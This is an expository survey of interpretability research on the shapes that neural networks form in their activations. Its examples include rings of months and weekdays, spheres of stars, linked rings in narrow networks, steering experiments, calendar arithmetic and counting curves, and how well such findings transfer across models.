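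In the leading pair of components, shifting a chord by one semitone rotates it by 150°. Shifting it by seven semitones, a musical fifth, rotates it by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the ring is the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

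Since the researchers computed these embeddings directly from the table, any table with the symmetry would give good agreement. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a more independent test. Its third layer had the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. The researchers chose that layer because it showed the structure strongly, so its similarity is probably higher than a typical layer's.

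The third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which objects are close together. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts three components that form a sphere, then five that vary twice as finely, then seven finer still. These patterns, called spherical harmonics, are the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. Storan and colleagues found the predicted order in five of seven models.

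| Model | Variation in similarity explained by angle | Variation in sky position recovered by a linear map | Harmonic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 93% | clear |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 91% | clear |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | 90% | clear |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 87% | clear |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 90% | clear |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24% | 84% | borderline |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | 63% | scrambled |

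This evidence covers more models than the Gemma comparison, but it tests only half of the argument. The team had no access to the models' training text, so they measured whether the similarity between activations depends on angle. When it does, harmonics follow mathematically. The results do not show that word counts produced the dependence, and they do not explain why GPT-OSS-120B is different.

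To look for a source in text, they searched 24 old astronomy books and selected the four whose co-occurrences significantly matched the objects' positions. Embeddings from those four placed the objects roughly on the true sphere, with a similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions, although selecting the books this way favoured that result. Simulations suggested that embeddings from 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would reach the similarity of 0.92 found in Mistral Large 2.

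### What should happen when the data change

According to this theory, a change in the symmetry of the data should change the shape. Even if the symmetry remains, a change in C can change which ring is most visible. In the twelve-month example, suppose months six apart began to appear together more often, increasing C(6) by c. This would lower λ₁ by c and raise λ₂ by c. Once c exceeds 0.48, months six apart co-occur slightly more than neighbouring months, and the ring with two cycles a year becomes the largest. The leading plane would still show a loop, but January and July would share a position on it.

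Researchers have tested some predictions of this kind. When the experiment with number words removed the seasonal information, the order of the months disappeared. When Storan and colleagues kept only the 16 per cent or so of uses of "may" that seemed to refer to the month, the average match with the predicted ring rose from 0.90 to 0.96. The Wikipedia sample that produced the ring of months showed no relation between how often star names occurred together and the stars' positions in the sky, partly because many star names have other meanings. The four guides did show the relation, with less than 1 per cent as many words, so the subject and style of the text mattered more than the amount.

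These tests compare word counts or embeddings computed from those counts. Neither team trained a language model on text whose symmetry had been deliberately altered. One direct experiment would be to replace each month in the training text with a random one, which should remove the ring. Another would be to swap "March" and "September" throughout, which should keep the ring but swap those two labels. Fu and colleagues did something similar when they randomly replaced the numbers in a model's training text, after which a probe could not read the last digit.

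### Interlocked rings

The argument from data assumes that the model can represent the shape its training favours. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study cases where it can't. They take two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, treat each as a class, and ask which networks can separate them if no layer has more than three units.

The linking number measures how many times one closed curve winds through another. In a flat drawing of the two curves, each place where one crosses the other counts as +1 or −1, according to their directions, and the linking number is half the sum. Two interlocked rings have a linking number of 1 or −1. For two separate rings that overlap only in the drawing, the crossings cancel and the result is zero. Both pairs have the same Betti numbers, (2, 2, 0), because linking depends on how the rings lie in space and not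 on the shape of either ring.

A classifier's last step separates classes with a flat boundary. If a plane separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number is zero. A network that perfectly classifies two interlocked rings therefore has to unlink them before the last step.

A plain network of width three with ReLU activations cannot do this at any depth, and Ren and Lim prove it by considering each operation in turn:

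- An invertible linear step rotates, stretches or reflects the whole space. This can change the sign of the linking number, but not its size.
- ReLU never reverses the order of two values. If every point slides in a straight line to its new position, points from different rings cannot meet on the way unless they also end in the same place. The linking number therefore stays the same.
- A linear step that is not invertible flattens the space. The flattened images of linked rings must cross, so points from both classes land in the same position, and no later layer can tell them apart.

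The proof applies to every continuous activation function that only rises or only falls, including the sigmoid and tanh. It also extends to higher dimensions.

### Which designs can unlink them

Unlinking requires a fold, which brings two sides of the space together. The simplest example is the absolute value, which sends both −3 and 3 to 3. A residual connection makes this possible with ReLU, because

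|x| = x + 2 × ReLU(−x).

The residual connection supplies the first x and the layer supplies the rest. GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in recent networks, can fold without a residual connection because they fall slightly below zero before rising. Attention can produce a V-shaped response to a coordinate, which acts as a fold over a limited range. Ren and Lim prove this with a small two-token construction.

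| Design, with every layer limited to the dimension of the data | Merge pieces | Fill holes | Unlink two rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible networks | no | no | no |
| Plain network, ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | yes | yes | no |
| Autoencoder with an equally narrow middle layer | yes | yes | no |
| Plain network, GELU or Swish | yes | yes | yes |
| ResNet | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention without residual connections | yes | yes | yes |

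The limit on width is essential, because a plain ReLU network with one extra unit per layer can classify the rings. The extra unit provides a fourth dimension, in which the rings can move past each other. The plain-language summary of *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* on the conference website omits this condition and says that a plain network cannot separate the rings however deep it is. Naitzat and colleagues' plain ReLU networks, which had at least 15 units per layer, separated interlocked rings almost perfectly.

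Most networks in practice are wide enough to avoid the problem. Two shapes can have a nonzero linking number only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space. In a layer with 768 units, two loops never link, and two classes would need dimensions that add up to 767 to link. A standard transformer also has residual connections and attention, and usually an activation function that can fold the space. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect different shapes in models such as Llama and Mistral. It matters more for networks with a narrow layer that all the information must pass through.

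### What training finds

Ren and Lim trained networks of width three on 6,000 points from two thickened rings, with 30 seeds for each design and depth.

| Depth | ReLU, mean (best) | GELU, mean (best) | ResNet, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% (92.8%) | 89.3% (92.9%) | 97.5% (100%) |
| 5 | 77.1% (92.5%) | 90.0% (100%) | 98.5% (100%) |
| 8 | 63.1% (92.6%) | 91.1% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) |

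No plain ReLU network exceeded 92.8 per cent, even with 20 layers. In the best five-layer ReLU network, the rings had collided after two layers. In the best GELU network and the best ReLU network with residual connections, the linking number fell to zero after one layer, and the rings then moved apart.

However, the average GELU network scored only about 90 per cent, which means that many of these networks did not find a solution their design allows. Other results show the same gap between what a design can do and what training achieves. With ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions, plain ReLU networks of width seven averaged 87.9 per cent. Width eight removes the theoretical barrier, but networks of that width averaged 86.7 per cent, and the average rose to 98.8 per cent only at width 21. In five dimensions, with ten or more pairs of linked spheres, ReLU networks with residual connections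 did about as well as those without, although residual networks are more capable in theory.

Evidence from real images is weaker. Ren and Lim reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to three principal components and looked for linked loops between classes. In narrow convolutional networks without residual connections, the best activation function that can fold outperformed the best one that cannot by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, which were usually linked, and by 0.1 on frogs and ships, which usually were not. But random three-dimensional projections produced links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes, so the projection may create many of the links. Ren and Lim present the result as a correlation and make no claim about links in the original 3,072 dimensions.

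### Combining the two arguments

In theory, a network's architecture limits the shapes it can produce, and the data influences which of these training favours. A ring of months needs only two dimensions, and every architecture researchers have examined for it has far more, so the data can determine the shape and the ring should recur across these architectures.

In other cases the architecture determines the shape. Whatever the training data, networks that add the embeddings of two numbers before the first layer can't form the torus that appears in networks that concatenate them. In the narrow networks above, the same two rings collide in one architecture and separate in another.

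Sometimes several arrangements fit the data and the design equally well. In modular addition with n = 59, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor leaves the complete set of correct sums unchanged. The data therefore don't favour any of the 29 circular orders, and networks trained from different seeds learn different ones. By contrast, months co-occur less often the further apart they are in the year, which makes the wave with one cycle a year the strongest. This would explain why the months appear in calendar order across models, while the circles in small arithmetic networks have the same shape but different orders.

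Both theories leave out much of what happens inside a language model. The proof for word embeddings covers one fixed vector per word, and the linking theorem covers the separation of classes. Neither predicts the separate circle that Engels and colleagues found for Mistral's answers to weekday questions.

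## Intervention experiments on whether models use the shapes

GPT-2 small represents weekdays and months in rings but cannot do simple calendar sums. Even a model that does them well may not use the circular order. Adding one to seven days to a weekday gives only 49 possible questions, so a network could store the answers as a table. It would need a distinct point for each day, but the points could be in any arrangement. Researchers have therefore tested three claims separately: that changing a day's position on the ring changes the answer, that positions between the days mean something, and that the model finds the answer by moving around the ring.

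### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the starting day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models processed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so only the part of the activation in the plane still distinguished one day from another.

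They made 294 such replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the starting value moves to the end of the prompt.

The plane their unsupervised search found in layer 8 of Mistral also worked. The researchers measured the effect as the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a more negative value means a stronger effect. The average was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted to the task. The plane from the unsupervised search transferred much better to layer 6, where the average was −2.32, compared with 0.029 for the fitted plane.

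These results are good evidence that both models use the information in the plane. But each replacement put the activation at the point for a real day or month, so a model that used a stored table would pass the same test. The team also tried points across the plane in layer 5 of Mistral, at 100 angles and distances of up to twice the circle's radius. The answer with the highest score depended mainly on the angle. This fits a circular code but cannot show that the code is continuous, because with only seven possible answers, a map of the top answer will consist of separate regions either way.

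To argue for continuity, Engels and colleagues relied instead on the observation that, in layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They did not test whether the model used these small shifts.

### Steering between the days

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations through the gaps between the representations of the days. They did this in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The ring at this position represents the answer, whereas Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the starting day.

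The team averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, which cut through the middle of the ring, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

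To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's average outputs, each a list of probabilities for the seven days and for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when they are identical. For example, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 from one that is certain of Monday. On weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the activation curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the output curve than straight-line steering did.

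The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

The same model can also form shapes for structures that appear only in the prompt. The team assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a grid or a cylinder and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk through those points. Distances along the fitted surfaces had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs in both cases, although a cylinder has a loop and a grid does not. On the grid, steering along one dimension changed the predicted position in that dimension and left the position in the other dimension almost unchanged.

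Their only other network was a small recurrent one, trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve they form moved the car smoothly in the predicted frames. The car's position runs from a wall to a goal and does not wrap around, yet the curve closed on itself because the network gave the two ends similar activations. A loop in the activations would therefore be a poor guide to the topology of the car's position.

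The weekday results show that the ring of answers affects Llama's output. They are weaker evidence about the gaps between the days, because the researchers interpolated those parts of both curves. An output counts as natural if it lies near a smooth curve through seven averages, even if ordinary prompts never produce it.

### Seven spokes

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim) tested whether the gaps between days matter to the model's computation. The test built on earlier findings that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If the days are seven separate states, sensitivity to small changes should be low at each day and higher between them.

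They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", where the context gives no reason to predict a weekday next. They changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, in layer 28 for Llama and Mistral and layer 42 for GPT-2 XL. To do this they used the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate in the later layer changes when each coordinate in layer 2 changes slightly. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives the overall sensitivity across all directions.

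Sensitivity in Llama had seven minima, one at each weekday. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. When the researchers moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The table gives the ratio of the sensitivity between days to the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
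|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, but the other differences are modest. In GPT-2 XL, the effect is weak along the ring and almost absent in other directions, so the evidence for spokes comes mainly from Llama and Mistral, which are similar in size and design.

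To check whether the pattern arises simply because the vocabulary contains seven weekday names, the team excluded all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and recalculated the changes. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were. The weekday names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

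### What might lie between Monday and Tuesday

A minimum in sensitivity is only indirect evidence of a separate state, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes the plateaus. They therefore looked for inputs that would fill the gaps, testing only Llama.

Time of day is an obvious candidate. If the ring represented time continuously, with each day's point at noon, the hours just after midnight would lie about 26° from that point, almost halfway to the previous day. In sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", the time moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. As Engels and colleagues had reported, early hours moved it towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay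 outside the plane of the ring.

The model also made no detectable use of the small shifts. The team gave it openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring that separates "early" from "late" moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

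Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference. As the preference for one day weakened, the activations moved inwards along that day's spoke instead of around the ring towards the other day. With an even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre. Once the prompt favoured the other day, most lay along that day's spoke. Five other sets of wordings gave the same pattern, although the spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

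Finally, the team collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to fit the ring's plane and analysed the rest. The points for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, so the gaps between days at first seemed well populated. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven clusters, because context had mostly moved the whole ring without rotating it.

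This is strong evidence about sentences that name a day of the week, but something else could still lie in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, and the excerpts could not include that case because they all ended in the name of a day.

### Whether layer and prompt explain the conflict

Gupta and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft's team had used. When they steered the weekday token in layer 2, the ratio along the ring was 3.56, almost the same as the 3.71 for ordinary sentences. The response at the answer position in layer 28 was much smoother. The disagreement is therefore largely explained by where the researchers intervened, not by the difference in prompts.

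That difference involves both the layer and the position in the prompt, which are difficult to separate. Steering the weekday token changed the answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 but no longer changed it by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no effect before layer 18 and succeeded 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. The two positions can be compared at few layers, if any.

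We would also expect a smooth response near the output from either kind of representation. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, and the final step turns gradual changes in the logits into gradual changes in probability. After layer 2, many more layers can move an intermediate activation towards one day or another. Wurgaft and colleagues are probably right that their curve is a good path for controlling the answer in late layers, but their experiment doesn't show that the model represents times between one day and the next.

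The disagreement with Engels and colleagues is different because both teams saw shifts in the same direction but disagree about what the shifts mean. The newer study measured the size of the shifts and tested their effect, but in Llama, while the original plot came from Mistral. Repeating the measurement in Mistral would be a simple way to check whether the models differ.

Persistent homology cannot settle this dispute, because seven evenly spaced points produce a loop whether or not anything lies between them. The result for weekdays also may not hold for concepts with more values. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

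### Adding months in base 10

None of these experiments shows how a model gets from the starting day to the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not calculate on a circle of twelve months, as one might expect from small networks trained only on modular addition, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms both calculate with circles fitted to the task.

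The experiments covered months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition. Each involved finding a small set of directions that carried a particular piece of information, then testing them by copying them from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting value at the last token worked more than 95 per cent of the time in the calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the answer began to work. The model therefore combines the two inputs at this step. But the team could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

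The clearest evidence comes from copying the result between different tasks. When the team copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and when they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Across such transfers from months to addition, the model gave the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month.

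Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them. On a circle of twelve months they would be the same point, so the model cannot have been using such a circle at this stage. The model often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In some of its mistakes, then, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

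Circles are still involved in the addition, but their periods follow the decimal system. The activations encode the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 share a position on it, and the circle of period 20 separates them. The team located the circles using addition prompts alone, then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the circular signals to ten times their normal strength, which suggests that these signals alone do not fully control the later layers.

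Within the layer's MLP, addition depends mostly on a group of 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units in that MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent. Nearly all the units that matter for calendar sums belong to the same group.

This account is compatible with the replacement experiments by Engels and colleagues. Moving a month's activation around the ring changes the number that enters the sum, so the answer changes even if the model never adds angles on that ring. The weekday and month circles represent the input and, later, the answer, while the calculation between them uses other shapes.

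Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and say that the mechanism may not generalise to other models. Many architectures have number embeddings with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are part of the mechanism, but a model could have these embeddings and still answer calendar questions in another way.

### Counting characters on a curve

Some of the most detailed evidence that a model calculates with a curved shape comes from predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, compare that with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits.

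The researchers averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, so someone who had used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The model then uses the curve to estimate the space left on the line. Some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond when the end of the line is near. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate.

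Removing the curve's main directions greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, the line contained 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for 42 with that for another count, in only the six dimensions, changed whether the model started a new line.

The mechanism also suggested that the symbols "@@" could disrupt the model's prediction, because in listings of changes to computer code they can mark a place from which to count. When the team inserted them into ordinary text, they drew attention away from the previous line break and did disrupt the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive ones were related to code.

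*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives partial support from another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its average activations for different character counts also follow a helix-like curve, and removing the curve's top three directions in layer 5 sharply increases line-breaking errors at every width tested. Llama is not especially accurate even before this intervention, missing the target width by 13.5 characters on average. The ablation shows that the curve matters in Llama too, but it does not test whether attention heads rotate the curve in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues published graphs of the relevant features in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B but did not analyse the mechanism in those models.

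### Comparing numbers on a line

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) reports a different conclusion for another kind of comparison, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers form a curve in this model too, but changing a single direction in layer 13 was enough to change the answer.

An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. The relevant part of the activation is then

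x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise or fall with the number. Each pair of numbers becomes a point in a plane, and a straight boundary separates the pairs in which the first number is larger. A few units in layer 14 compare the numbers over limited ranges, and units in layer 15 combine the results.

The model passes on which of the two numbers is larger, rather than the larger number's value. When the team copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the copied activations indicated that the first number was larger. With three numbers, the model again used straight directions and marked whether the second and third numbers were each the largest so far.

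Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve helps with comparison because a linear operation can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift a line. Qwen avoids this limitation by placing two lines in a plane, where later units draw the boundary. Models can therefore use either method, and a researcher cannot determine which one a model uses just by seeing a curve in its activations.

The tasks also differ in how much precision they require. Line breaking depends on how many characters remain, and a small error can put a word on the wrong line. In the Qwen experiments, the numbers in each prompt had different first digits and were at least 10 apart. A rough position along a straight line is enough for such pairs, but the curve might still matter for closer ones, such as 47 and 48. Hindupur and colleagues also tested whether the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, not whether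 they are necessary, so the model could also be using the curve.

The two studies used different models and different tasks, so their results cannot show which difference is responsible for the disagreement. Betti numbers would not reveal the disagreement, because they are the same for a straight line and an open curve.

### Which models the interventions cover

| Finding | Main model or models | Tests in other models |
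|---|---|---|
| Circles carry the starting day or month (Engels and colleagues) | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 small has the circles but cannot do the sums |
| Steering along the curve gives smooth changes (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | similar result in a small video network |
| Weekdays behave as seven states (*Spokes, not a Ring*) | Llama 3.1 8B | sensitivity only: clear in Mistral 7B, weak in GPT-2 XL |
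| Base-10 addition for calendar sums (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | none |
| Attention heads rotate a counting curve (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | similar curve matters in Llama 3.1 8B; rotation not tested |
| Comparison along straight directions (Hindupur and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | none |

Much of this evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. This makes the studies easier to combine into one account of how that model handles a calendar question, but leaves open whether Mistral, which has very similar rings, adds months the same way. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months in Mistral would test this directly. If Mistral answered "February", it would probably share at least Llama's conversion from a base-10 sum to a month.

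## How far other interpretability findings transfer between models

Nobody knows how typical Llama 3.1 8B is of language models. Research on attention heads, code and object recognition has the same problem, but some studies in those areas have compared many more models, so they give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect between models.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats generalising between models as a sampling problem. A psychologist who tests 100 people wants to learn about people in general and chooses the sample accordingly. Interpretability researchers also want general conclusions, but they have not agreed on which population of models they are studying or what would count as a representative sample. The available models exist because a company or research group had a use for them, so they are a skewed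 sample of possible models.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. They cannot match attention heads or units by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, and work on shapes includes an example of each.

| Correspondence | What the models have in common | Example from work on shapes |
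|---|---|---|
| Functional | components that do the same job | moving a weekday around its ring changes the answer in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| Developmental | when the mechanism appears in training | loops change fastest early in fine-tuning in four language models |
| Positional | the layer, or the relative depth | fails for the circle of edge filters, which dominates layer 5 of VGG16 but not of VGG19 |
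| Relational | links with other components | attention heads that rotate a counting curve, examined only in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Configurational | geometry in weight space or activation space | circles of dates in Llama, Qwen and Gemma |

A claim that a ring or torus recurs across models is configurational, one of the five kinds of correspondence Trott distinguishes between mechanisms. Trott treats matching function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other four kinds as added detail. By that standard, most topological comparisons show that geometry matches without first showing that function does.

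To try out the scheme, Trott studied attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which had 14 to 410 million parameters and were all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, he measured how much each head attended to the previous token in ten English stories.

In all four sizes, such heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, though larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply. One smooth curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all 36 networks. The heads' position varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

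Over the course of training, the curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. If one jumped from zero to one at the 11th checkpoint and the other at the 12th, the correlation would still be 0.87. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the test doesn't show whether the heads correspond in function.

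### The same code concepts in different layers

*What, Where, and How* gives a clearer example of position failing to transfer. It compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as the "for" loop. One set of prompts uses the construct as working code, and a second set contains the same keyword only as text, for instance inside a comment. A unit counts as part of a construct's circuit if its absolute activation exceeds 0.5 on every prompt in the first set. The main measure is the fraction of those units that do not also respond to the keyword as text.

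The constructs with the most dedicated units are roughly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. These correlations leave more than half of the variation in ranks unexplained. In Qwen, for example, the fraction of dedicated units for simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break" is over three times that for constructs with a nested body, while in DeepSeek the two fractions are almost equal.

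The layers differ much more. The fraction peaks around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, in both programming languages. Some of this gap might come from the threshold, because activations vary in size between layers and models. A cut-off of 0.5 may be strict in one layer and lenient in another, and nearly every unit in Qwen's late layers passes it. With only one training run of each model, the study also cannot show whether architecture, training data or chance causes the difference. Still, the gap is a good reason to search every layer of a second model before concluding that it lacks a shape found in the first.

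### Object dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied a far larger sample. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. For each model they made a table, S, of the similarities between all pairs of images, and approximated it as

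S ≈ W × Wᵀ,

where W gives every image 50 scores, none of them negative. Each column of W is a dimension, with high scores for images that belong together, such as pictures of food.

To measure universality, they matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another in the way that maximised total agreement. The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their columns. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected so that zero is the level expected if the images were shuffled.

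Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. The practical maximum is 0.84, the agreement typically found when the analysis is repeated on a single model, so the most universal dimensions reached 64 per cent of it. Untrained networks scored close to zero. Volunteers who looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions found no recognisable theme in 78 per cent of the least universal ones, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped images by concept, such as animals or household objects, or by concept and appearance together.

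However, removing a dimension peculiar to one model damages the reconstruction of the similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. A researcher who studied only the shared dimensions would therefore miss much of how each model organises images.

Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were (correlations of 0.08 and −0.04). Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same classification task. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to rule out sizeable effects. Among ten self-supervised networks, for example, those trained with one family of objectives scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the rest, a difference that just missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

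Groups of networks trained on single tasks did score lower, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12 against a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored about half as high as models trained on varied objects. The universality of a model's dimensions correlated most strongly with how well the model predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques (0.74) and human judgements of which object is the odd one out (0.76).

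This method could understate how closely a ring in one model matches a ring in another. Suppose two models have identical, evenly spaced rings of months, and the analysis divides each ring into four arcs of three months, starting with January to March in one model and February to April in the other. Only two of the three months in each arc then match, which gives a squared cosine of (2/3)² = 0.44 before correction, even though the rings are the same.

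### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts representations shared across models among five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

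The main measure is neighbour overlap. The researchers took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report 0.135 for one typical pair, an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

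Other measures compare the whole cloud at once. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Loyola and colleagues used to compare colours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues saw only a "very weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA.

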